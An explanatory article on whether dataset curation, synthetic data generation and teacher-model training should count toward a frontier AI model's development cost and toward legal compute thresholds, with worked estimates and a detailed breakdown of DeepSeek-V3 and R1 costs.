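# Counting Dataset Work and Teacher-Model Training in the Cost of Developing a Frontier AI Model

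## What goes into building a model and why people add up the cost

The development cost of an AI model is what its developer spends, in money or computation, to produce it. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, the figure that companies quote usually covers only the final training run. That run directly sets the released model's weights (also known as parameters), the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Before it, developers gather and clean an enormous body of text, pay people or run other models to write more, and often train a separate model to act as a teacher. Regulators, companies and researchers disagree about how much of this earlier work to include in the model's total.

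In 2019, the company Hugging Face released DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate BERT, a larger model from Google. Developers call this distillation, with the larger model as the teacher and the smaller one as the student. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and staff from Google DeepMind report that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and that its training took 3% of the computation used to train BERT. If BERT's training took 100 units of computation, DistilBERT's own training took 3. Including BERT's training brings the total to 103, and including the computation used to run BERT to produce outputs for the student to copy brings it to somewhat more than 103.

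The low answer seems fair for DistilBERT because Google had already paid for BERT and put it online for anyone to download. But if one company trains both models, keeps the large one to itself and sells the small one, it has spent at least 103 units to get its product. Quoting a cost of 3 would mislead anyone who hoped to do the same from scratch.

Frontier AI companies use some models to teach others. Meta taught the small and mid-sized models of its Llama 4 family with a much larger one, Behemoth. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 partly learned. However, DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own pre-trained base, so adding all of R1's cost to V3's would count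 that base twice.

### The stages of development

Work on a model starts with collecting data. Developers crawl web pages, license books and news archives, and commission text from writers, programmers and other specialists. Much of the resulting raw corpus is unusable as it stands.

Engineers turn the corpus into a training set through a process usually called dataset curation. They strip out page menus and duplicate documents, score what remains for quality, discard the low scorers, and decide in what proportions to mix code, prose and mathematics. Auxiliary models, which are trained only to help train another model, do much of the scoring. A typical one is a classifier that rates web pages. Developers can also use models to enrich the data, for example by expanding a bare mathematics problem into individual steps of reasoning.

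Some developers then compress the dataset into a much smaller one that keeps most of its value for training, for instance by grouping similar documents and selecting a few from each group. This takes extra computation but reduces the computation needed for each later training run on the smaller dataset.

Another source of training data is text written by a model, known as synthetic data. Microsoft's phi-4 is at the high end for the share of compute spent on this. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o took compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget. For Kimi K2, the Chinese lab Moonshot had models generate practice environments with tool specifications, tasks and marking schemes. The result is closer to a set of exercises than to a text corpus, and it is hard to say which of the steps that produced it count as generating data.

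Throughout development, researchers run experiments. They train many small models to learn which data mixture, architecture or learning rate works best, and sometimes start a large run and abandon it. These experiments produce a recipe for the final run and a record of what failed. Their cost is the hardest to assign to a single model, because the company may use one finding in every model it builds afterwards. Casper and colleagues otherwise want a broad count, but they treat basic research of this kind as a grey area.

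A teacher model has its own dataset, experiments and final training run. The student needs only the teacher's outputs, which are either finished text or, in distillation proper, the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Distillation therefore requires computing power to train the teacher, run it to produce those outputs, and train the student. Reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, also belong at this stage. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. A lab may generate millions of answers while building a reward model.

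The last step is the final training run. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes two stages of training. Pre-training gives a model its ability to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Developers usually also fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. The balance among these parts has shifted. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of. Only a year or so later, DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute on the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning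 model, as on pre-training its base model.

### Money and computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the number of these operations that went into training a model, under some counting rule. People can easily confuse it with chip speed, which is the number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler convert speed to total operations for Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. One chip running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a cluster.

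Some spending also involves very little computation. If a company pays mathematicians $200 each for 10,000 worked proofs, it spends $2 million and uses almost no compute. If it has a model write the proofs instead, it may spend very little, nearly all of it on compute. Casper and colleagues recommend separate limits on cost and on compute because a developer could manipulate the mix of human and machine data to hold down whichever total the regulator watches. Compute is also harder to count than cost when a developer pays a rival for access to its model, because the developer knows exactly what it paid but has little idea how many operations the answers took.

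Computation can be converted into dollars, but the rate changes over time. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip, which they considered rather optimistic, and they left out staff and all computation other than the large pre-training run. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, so their prices are now out of date.

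SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used both measures. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run slightly above 10^26 operations would have cost well under $100 million, so the bill would not have covered it.

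### Two rules of thumb

Outsiders can estimate the operations in a training run from two numbers. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on, then

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. To learn from that token, the training software works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations again, which makes 4 more. Running a finished model requires only the forward part, so

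running compute ≈ 2 × N × D,

where D is now the number of tokens that the model reads or writes. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and for those N means the active parameters. Both formulas leave out some smaller terms, such as the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to one another. They are good enough for the comparisons that matter here, where totals differ by whole multiples.

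Training a student model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 operations. If a teacher model with 100 billion parameters wrote a quarter of those tokens, or 500 billion, writing them took 2 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^11) = 10^23 operations, nearly as many as the student's whole training run. If the teacher had itself trained on 10 trillion tokens, that training took 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

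| What the total includes | Operations | Multiple of the student's own run |
|---|---|---|
| The student's run | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1 |
| The run and the writing of the synthetic data | 2.2 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| The run, the synthetic data and the teacher's training | 6.2 × 10^24 | 52 |

The sizes are invented, and a teacher closer in size to its student would give a smaller spread. The proportions also depend on assigning the teacher's entire cost to this one student, although a company may well use the same teacher for several models.

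### What people want the total for

People add up development costs for at least four reasons, and the right boundary may differ from one to the next.

Before a model goes on the market, regulators want a number that roughly predicts what it will be able to do. For them, the best choice of what to count is the one that gives the most accurate prediction, which is an empirical question. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the known scaling laws (measured regularities linking computation to a model's error in predicting text) concern pre-training. Later data make that choice look weaker. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement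 learning, which is a reason to count the whole final training run. The data don't show whether also counting a teacher model's training would improve the prediction.

Lawmakers also use cost to tell rich developers from poor ones, so that start-ups do not carry duties they cannot afford. For this purpose, it hardly matters which model an expense belongs to. A company that could afford to train a huge teacher model has large resources whether or not anyone counts that expense toward a particular student model, and a figure for the whole company would work at least as well. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes one such figure, a breakdown of how the company allocates its computing.

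A competitor, an investor or a government that restricts chip exports may instead want to know how much it would cost to repeat the work. That depends on what the imitator can obtain. If the teacher model is free to download, its training costs the imitator nothing. If its owner sells access, the imitator pays for the outputs, at a price that may bear little relation to what the owner spent on training. If the owner keeps it private, the imitator has to build a substitute, and may also have to repeat experiments that the original developer never published. But starting later lets the imitator skip dead ends that others have described and do the same computation on cheaper chips. The cost of repeating the work can therefore be higher or lower than what the first developer spent.

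A company's own accounts include each dollar once, so the computing bill for a teacher model is not repeated for every student model trained from it. The accounts also include salaries, data licences and failed runs. Proposals for regulatory counts tend to be narrower. The definition of development that Casper and colleagues use excludes human labour, operations and hardware purchases. They presumably mean the labour of the developer's own staff, since they do treat human-written data as a cost. Working out a cost per model from a company's accounts requires dividing the shared bills among the models, and the accounts don't contain a rule for doing so.

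### Compute thresholds

The first of these purposes has the most legal weight, because two large jurisdictions have written it into law. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law presumes that a model is advanced enough to warrant extra duties. The EU's threshold is 10^25. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above it is presumed to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

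The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report when they deploy one, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Regulators like compute as a measure because it can be known early. A developer plans the parameters and tokens of a large run in advance, so it can estimate the operations before training starts and calculate them before release, while capability can't be tested until there is a model. Compute also correlates with capability, and cloud providers can check how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler, who make this case, acknowledge that the correlation is loose. Compute tracks a model's error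 in predicting text, which tracks capability, which tracks risk, but each of these links is imperfect. They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A fixed threshold still needs a rule about what counts towards it. California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention datasets or teachers. The EU counts cumulative compute, which also includes the earlier compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose the teacher of the invented student above were twice as large and trained on twice as many tokens. Its training would then take 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The student's own run would still be only about one-eightieth of the EU threshold, but a count that included the teacher's training would be well over it.

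Real models are now close enough to these thresholds for the counting rule to matter. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and that the company had favoured 10^25 since June, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, adds that McCandlish confirmed that the disclosed compute figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that one of the year's models, Claude Opus 4.8, may have learned partly from a larger Anthropic model, Mythos 5. If the guess is right, Opus 4.8 could fall below California's threshold when only its own training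 is counted, but above it when Mythos 5's training is included.

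## The case for counting only the training of the released model

The simplest answer is to count only the final training run. Training a teacher such as Meta's Behemoth then counts toward the teacher's own total but not toward any student's, and filtering a dataset is not counted at all. The industry body for frontier developers recommends rules close to this, California has put a similar definition into law, and Epoch AI follows nearly the same convention in its public database of models. The result is an incomplete measure of what a model cost, but the case for it is that different people can calculate it, agree on it and act on it.

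### The Frontier Model Forum's rules

*Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the most detailed set of narrow rules. The Forum, which represents major technology companies, would prefer thresholds based directly on what models can do. It offers its rules for use while laws still rely on compute as a stand-in.

The Forum leaves out recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable. The backward pass of training uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Recomputing everything would add one forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter per token on top of the usual 6, so the chips would do a third more work to produce an identical model. Leaving out that extra work seems right if the purpose is to predict capability.

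The Forum also leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model, on the grounds that information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model". If a lab uses 10^25 operations on a run that fails, then starts from scratch and uses another 10^25, it reports only the 10^25 from the second run.

The Forum counts components as one model if they were trained together. If a developer joins several independently trained models and trains the combination further, all the computation counts toward one model. But a chat model and a safety filter that work side by side in a product are counted separately if they were never trained jointly. Where several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

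Teacher models, synthetic data and dataset curation don't appear in the brief. Casper and colleagues read its rules as leaving this work out, and they call the exclusion of teachers the "distillation loophole". The test of joint training supports their reading, because in ordinary distillation the student learns from the teacher's outputs, but nothing passes back to the teacher and the two never become one network. Codistillation, in which teacher and student train at the same time, is a harder case. Epoch AI notes that Meta used it for Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick and its teacher did train together in a sense, though probably not in the Forum's sense.

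### What earlier work leaves in the model

The Forum's reason for ignoring discarded branches is about information, so it matters what information each kind of earlier work passes on.

Engineers may learn from a failed run to lower the learning rate, which changes one number in the final run's settings file. A classifier used to filter training data contributes much more to the final run. If it sorts 10 billion web pages, its 10 billion decisions to keep or drop a page determine which text the model is trained on. The finished model contains none of the classifier's weights, but its own weights would be different without the classifier.

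A teacher passes on even more than a filter does. In distillation proper, the student receives the teacher's soft labels, which are its probabilities for each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is up to 100,000 numbers at every position in the text. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. If this doesn't count as explicit inclusion, it is hard to see what would. The Forum's reason therefore supports leaving out the failed run, but it is doubtful for the filter and doesn't apply to the teacher.

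The differences are a matter of degree, and they don't correspond to the amount of computation. A lab may train hundreds of small models to choose the proportions of code and prose in its dataset, but the final run uses only a few percentages from that work.

A defender of the narrow count could instead argue that it should include only the operations that set the weights and take every input as given. Nobody adds the labour of writing Wikipedia to the cost of a model that learns from it, and on this view text written by a model should be treated the same way. This is consistent, but it weakens the link between compute and capability, which was the Forum's reason for counting operations. A developer can't get more of Wikipedia by running more chips, but it can use chips to make better training data or a better teacher, and then use less compute in the final run.

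Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an earlier model, through distillation or related techniques, can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They add that current estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings, so the factor could be far off. If the estimate is right, a student model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could match a model trained from scratch with as many as 2 × 10^26. Under a narrow count, only the second model would exceed California's threshold.

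### California's definition

California's statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. The count "shall include" computing power used for the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and any other significant changes the developer makes to an earlier model. New York adopted nearly the same wording in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

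This count is broader than the one Heim and Koessler wanted, which covered only pre-training. Besides their point about scaling laws, they argued that re-measuring after each round of fine-tuning was impractical because outside companies often do the fine-tuning. They also thought later training was too small to matter, but the growth of reinforcement learning has since invalidated that objection.

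The definition doesn't mention datasets, synthetic data or teachers. Everything on the statute's list is training applied to the model itself or to the model it was built from, and a court might well count nothing else. A lawyer could still argue that "shall include" sets only a minimum, and that a student is "trained using" the computation that went into its teacher. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, treats the matter as unsettled. Curl suggests that the state may need to include a teacher's compute, since a developer could otherwise train a large teacher and distil it into a smaller model that has frontier capabilities but falls outside the law. Curl also admits that including it would blur the line between one model and another.

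The California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition. Under the law, it must consider whether developers can tell early if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria all favour a narrow count. But the department must also keep the definition accurate as the technology develops, so that it applies to models at the frontier. That requirement will conflict with the other criteria if distilled models reach the frontier with final runs below 10^26 operations.

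### Comparable figures

Epoch AI uses a narrow count in its database, defining a model's training compute as "pretrain + finetune". The sum includes reinforcement learning and weights every operation equally, but it excludes what Epoch calls ancillary uses, such as generating synthetic data.

An outsider can often estimate the released model's training compute in more than one way. Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Meta also reported about 1.72 million chip-hours. If training ran at 40% of the chip's peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, those chip-hours give 7.7 × 10^23 operations. The estimates differ by less than a tenth. To add the data work, Epoch would need the size of every classifier and the amount of text each one read, and developers seldom publish either. Even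 the narrow figure is available for only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the database, and a fuller figure would be available for far fewer.

Developers' figures are still comparable only if they all use the same method. The Forum would let a developer multiply chip-days by the chip's peak speed, at least for a first estimate. For Llama 2, that gives 1.9 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the other estimates. An overestimate is tolerable if the aim is to pick out models for a closer count.

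A more serious problem is that very different models can have equal figures. Epoch AI gives the example of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from the earlier GPT-4o. The extra training likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so Epoch's sum puts the two models close together. But o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Some of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

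The narrow count also gives very different totals for two ways of making a smaller model from a large one. Epoch AI's *Estimation* includes the training of any base model that a developer builds on, and California's definition seems to do the same. Suppose a lab has a model that took 10^26 operations to train. If the lab cuts that model down and trains the remainder for another 10^25 operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. If it trains a new small model for 10^25 operations on the large model's outputs, the total is 10^25. The second total leaves out the large run because the new model inherits none of its weights, although both smaller models depend on that run.

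Heim and Koessler played down such details because training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so small differences in method would soon stop mattering. This reasoning holds for recomputation, where an extra third equals about two and a half months of growth, but not for teacher models. Including the teacher's training raised the hypothetical student model's total 52-fold, which equals nearly three years of growth.

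Adding the teacher's operations one for one may not make the figures more comparable. Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how much each use of compute contributes to capability, let alone how the uses interact. An operation used on the teacher could contribute less to the student's capability than one used on the student, perhaps a tenth as much, or it could contribute more. This uncertainty is probably the best argument for the narrow count as a predictor of capability. But leaving the teacher out gives its operations a weight of zero, which is too low wherever distillation saves compute.

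### Figures known early

SB 53 applies to a developer that has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. Such a developer needs to estimate its computing power before the run begins, and it can do this for the final run from the planned number of parameters and tokens.

It is less clear that counting dataset work and teacher training would make the total harder to forecast. A lab normally finishes most of its filtering before pre-training starts, and an ordinary teacher is trained before its student. By the time the student's run begins, the lab can look up how much compute that work used. It still has to forecast the final run. Reinforcement learning may be the hardest part to forecast, because a lab can continue it for as long as scores improve, and California's count already includes it.

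When another developer trained the teacher, the student's developer may never learn how much compute went into it. The narrow rule already has this problem with base models. Curl points out that because Alibaba didn't disclose how much compute it used for Qwen, its family of downloadable models, both a company building on Qwen and a regulator may be unable to tell whether the resulting model is above 10^26.

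### Data and lessons that outlive a model

Much of a lab's spending is hard to assign to any one model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development compute spending that went to the final runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024 it was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, it was 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than large runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

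Such figures can support either side. They mean that a narrow count misses most of what these companies spend on developing models, but also that a broad count would have to assign that large share to individual models on uncertain grounds. A cleaned dataset may be used for five models, and a lesson about learning rates may be used for every model the company ever trains. Adding the full cost to each model would count the same work many times.

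Counting the same cost toward several models would make a company's accounts wrong, because they should include each dollar only once. It doesn't cause that problem for a threshold, which is checked against each model separately. The fifth student model trained on a teacher's outputs can also learn as much from them as the first. Wide use is a reason to divide a cost when deciding who should bear it, but not to set it at zero.

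The narrow rule avoids a regress. If a student's total includes its teacher, the teacher's total should presumably include its own teacher, and so on. Some of these links are also untraceable. Denain and Wu mention, without giving it much weight, that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. This could mean that Z.ai trained it on Claude's outputs, or only that the web now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote. A broad rule would need a cutoff to avoid counting every model whose writing has ended up in a web crawl.

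### A clear edge for a legal duty

A company that breaks SB 53 can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so it has a fair claim to know in advance whether the law applies. The Institute for Law & AI says in its comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), that thresholds also help keep regulation proportional and narrow, but it warns that numerical thresholds are especially prone to becoming obsolete.

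Counting only the released model's training sets a very clear boundary for a company that trains a model from scratch on human text. The boundary is less clear when the company starts from someone else's model. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. If the compute used for a Qwen model were above the threshold, and Airbnb fine-tuned that model for customer service, a cumulative reading could make Airbnb a frontier developer. Excluding the base model's compute would avoid this, but it would also let companies put near-frontier models on the market with little oversight. Curl suggests keeping the cumulative count but limiting the duties to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. That is reasonable, but whether the duties apply to a company would then depend partly on a judgement about its business.

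The boundary between training a model and generating its data can also be unclear within a single lab. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and another program grades them. California counts this stage, presumably including the computation used to write the answers. If the lab instead saves the good answers and fine-tunes the model on them later, writing them becomes synthetic data generation, which Epoch's convention excludes and California's definition doesn't mention. The lab may then report a lower total for much the same work and result.

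## The case for counting datasets and teachers in full

If a lab can lower its total by saving a model's answers and training on them later, an obvious fix is to count the computation used to generate the answers, whenever it took place. Casper and colleagues make the fullest case for this and extend it to teacher models and all work on the dataset. Two of their seven principles determine what belongs in a model's total. Under these, a developer should count the work that led up to the model, except work that produced resources already available to everyone. The other principles mostly concern how to do the count, and cover safety work, estimates, itemised reports and separate limits on cost and compute.

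Supporters of full counting worry mainly about evasion. Suppose a lab has 1.9 × 10^26 operations available and wants to avoid California's law. It trains a teacher with 9 × 10^25 operations, uses 10^25 to have the teacher write data, and trains a student with the remaining 9 × 10^25. Neither model's own training exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26, so the lab has no frontier model on a narrow count, even though the student's total on a full count is 1.9 × 10^26. The student may be less capable than a model trained with all that computation in one run, but the lab presumably expected the teacher to help, or it would have put everything into the student.

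### Needed, proximal or upstream

Casper and colleagues distinguish between work that is theoretically needed for a model, work proximal to its training, and work upstream of the final system.

Work is theoretically needed if a developer with perfect hindsight would still have to do it. This test excludes failed runs, because the developer could have chosen the right settings the first time, and recomputation, because a developer with enough memory could avoid it. The Frontier Model Forum excludes both, and Casper and colleagues consider these exclusions loopholes. Theoretical need is also an unstable test. With perfect hindsight, a developer wouldn't need a classifier to filter web pages, since it would already know which pages to keep. It wouldn't need to train the model either, since it could write down the finished weights.

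Proximity is how closely work is tied to training a model. Filtering text for a planned run is very close to training, while a general study of how neural networks learn is far from it. Work is upstream if something it produces, such as a dataset or a teacher model's answers, goes into the final system.

On this view, dataset creation, curation, compression and teacher training belong in the total because they are all both proximal and upstream. Compression is the clearest case of earlier work replacing part of the final run. Suppose a lab uses 10^24 operations to shrink a dataset to a quarter of its size, and this reduces the final run from 10^25 operations to 2.5 × 10^24. The lab's total computation has fallen by 65%, to 3.5 × 10^24 operations, but counting only the final run would show a fall of 75%.

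The first version of the paper by Casper and colleagues also counted work that was not upstream of the final model, while the later workshop version counts only "upstream" work. Suppose a lab abandons one run after 10^25 operations and then completes another of the same size. Under the first version, the total is 2 × 10^25. Under the later version, it could be either 2 × 10^25 or 10^25, depending on whether a lesson from the failed run counts as something that went into the model. Casper and colleagues' objection to the Forum's treatment of discarded branches suggests that they would include the failed run, but a company's lawyers could reasonably argue for leaving it out.

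### What stays outside the total

Casper and colleagues exclude hardware purchases, but this matters less than it might seem because a developer can still count its chip use at a rental price. That price also covers recomputation, since an hour of chip time costs the same whatever the chip is calculating.

The exclusion of labour is harder to apply. To prepare data for R1, DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite some of a model's reasoning in a more conversational style. It then used those examples to prompt a model to rewrite more, and people checked the results. If DeepSeek's own employees wrote the examples, their pay would apparently not count, but if DeepSeek had bought the same examples from an outside firm, the price would count as purchased data.

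Openly available resources are exempt, so a start-up that builds on a free model doesn't have to count that model's training. The exemption also ends part of the regress that a broad rule would create. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3's pre-training, but that some of the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those pages were already public, so DeepSeek would not have to count any of OpenAI's computation.

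The exemption doesn't cover resources that the same developer released recently. Without this limit, a company could publish a teacher, train a student on its outputs the next day, and leave the teacher out of the student's total. Casper and colleagues also allow a single "developer" to include several legal entities in formal partnership, so a company could not avoid counting the teacher by setting up a separate company to train it.

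These rules can give two identical models very different totals. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models from other companies on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by a version of R1. The examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained each model on them two or three times. For the version based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, this takes roughly 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 operations. Denain and Wu assume that fine-tuning on Nvidia's H800, the type of chip DeepSeek used, achieves 15–35% of its peak speed. At $2 an hour, the chip time would then cost about $3,000 to $9,000.

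Alibaba's base model is exempt because it was already open. But DeepSeek would have to add the cost of training R1 and its base model, for a total of about $5.9 million. An outside company that did the same fine-tuning with examples from the published R1 would report only a few thousand dollars.

If the purpose is to predict what a model can do, the total should not depend on who trained its teacher. The exemption is easier to defend as a way of directing regulators' attention, because once a strong teacher is free to download, a weaker student trained on its outputs adds little to what people can already do. The exemption also suits estimates of what a newcomer would have to spend.

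Purchases of data and of queries to another company's model count in full. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents each, those exchanges would have cost about $650,000, compared with the $141 million MiniMax spent on research and development compute in a year. Buying a teacher's answers may therefore add little to a student's cost, even when the teacher was very expensive to train.

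### DeepSeek-V3 and its $6 million

Casper and colleagues' main example is the $6 million quoted for DeepSeek-V3, which leaves out its teacher, R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the original figure as $5.576 million, for 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took more than 95% of those hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* derives the pre-training chip-hours from other details DeepSeek published. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, or about 180,000 chip-hours, and the dataset contained 14.8 trillion tokens.

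The figure covers only the price of chip time, so it leaves out any fees for data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes a company statement that DeepSeek licenses some proprietary datasets from outside providers. The statement doesn't link those datasets to V3, and DeepSeek describes V3's pre-training data as web pages and e-books. If DeepSeek did license any of V3's data, a full count should include the fees.

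DeepSeek states that the total also excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a system to see what difference it makes. The newsletter Interconnects, in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, at first described the cited numbers as not yet true. It then clarified that this referred mainly to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had explained that the costs were incomplete.

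*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account for R1. It describes how DeepSeek trained the model, and its supplement itemises the cost. The table below lists those items beside V3's.

| Item | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
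| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 as DeepSeek reported it** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creation of fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 as DeepSeek reported it** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| **Both together** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

R1's account is closer to a full count than V3's because it lists data creation separately and includes R1-Zero, which was in effect one of R1's teachers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, had it write reasoning for thousands of problems, and kept the correct, readable answers. It then started R1's training by training V3's base model on those answers, so R1 learned from R1-Zero's text but didn't inherit its weights. A narrow count would exclude R1-Zero and the data creation, leaving only $82,000 of the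 $294,000.

R1's figure is too low even by the narrow standard, because it also leaves out the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek had spent on that model. California's definition would include the base model. Adding it brings R1's total to about $5.65 million without R1-Zero and the data work, and about $5.86 million with them.

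### Which model taught V3

According to the V3 report, V3's reasoning data came from "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model", by way of expert models that DeepSeek trained for particular subjects. This teacher must have been an early version of R1, because DeepSeek released V3 before the finished R1 and used V3 to help train it. V3 was used to clean up R1's early training examples and to judge some of its later ones, and DeepSeek also reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1.

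The released R1 started from V3's base, but DeepSeek didn't disclose which base the internal version started from. If it also started from V3's, adding R1's full cost to V3's would give about $11.4 million, and nearly half of that would come from counting the base twice.

If the base model is counted once, only the work done on the teacher after pre-training remains to be added. If that work cost about as much as it did for the released R1, it would raise V3's total by $294,000, or 5.3%. This is only slightly above the Frontier Model Forum's threshold, which would accept approximations that change a model's training compute by less than 5%, so including the teacher would make little difference.

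The expert models add an unknown amount. DeepSeek reports only 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training. It later used the same number just to create R1's fine-tuning data, and reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 20 times as many. The V3 figure therefore probably does not cover training the experts or generating their data.

V3 had another teacher, V2.5, an earlier and smaller model that DeepSeek used to write training examples that didn't involve reasoning. DeepSeek had released V2.5 only a few months before V3, so the full count, applied strictly, would probably add V2.5's training, including its base. Even if this had cost as much as V3's whole reported run, which is very unlikely for a smaller model, V3's total with both teachers would be under $11.5 million. If the internal R1 had instead been built on V2.5's base, a single training run for that base would cover both teachers. But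 V2.5's examples went into a stage that took less than 0.2% of V3's reported chip time, so charging V3 for all of V2.5's training seems disproportionate.

The research that DeepSeek excluded could easily be a larger omission. There is no public figure for it, but at the other companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up about 10% to 23% of compute spending on research and development. If V3's run had the same share, DeepSeek would have spent about $20 million to $50 million on other research and development compute. This is a rough extrapolation from whole companies to one model, and some of the money would have paid for synthetic data, but it is still several times the highest estimate for V3's teachers.

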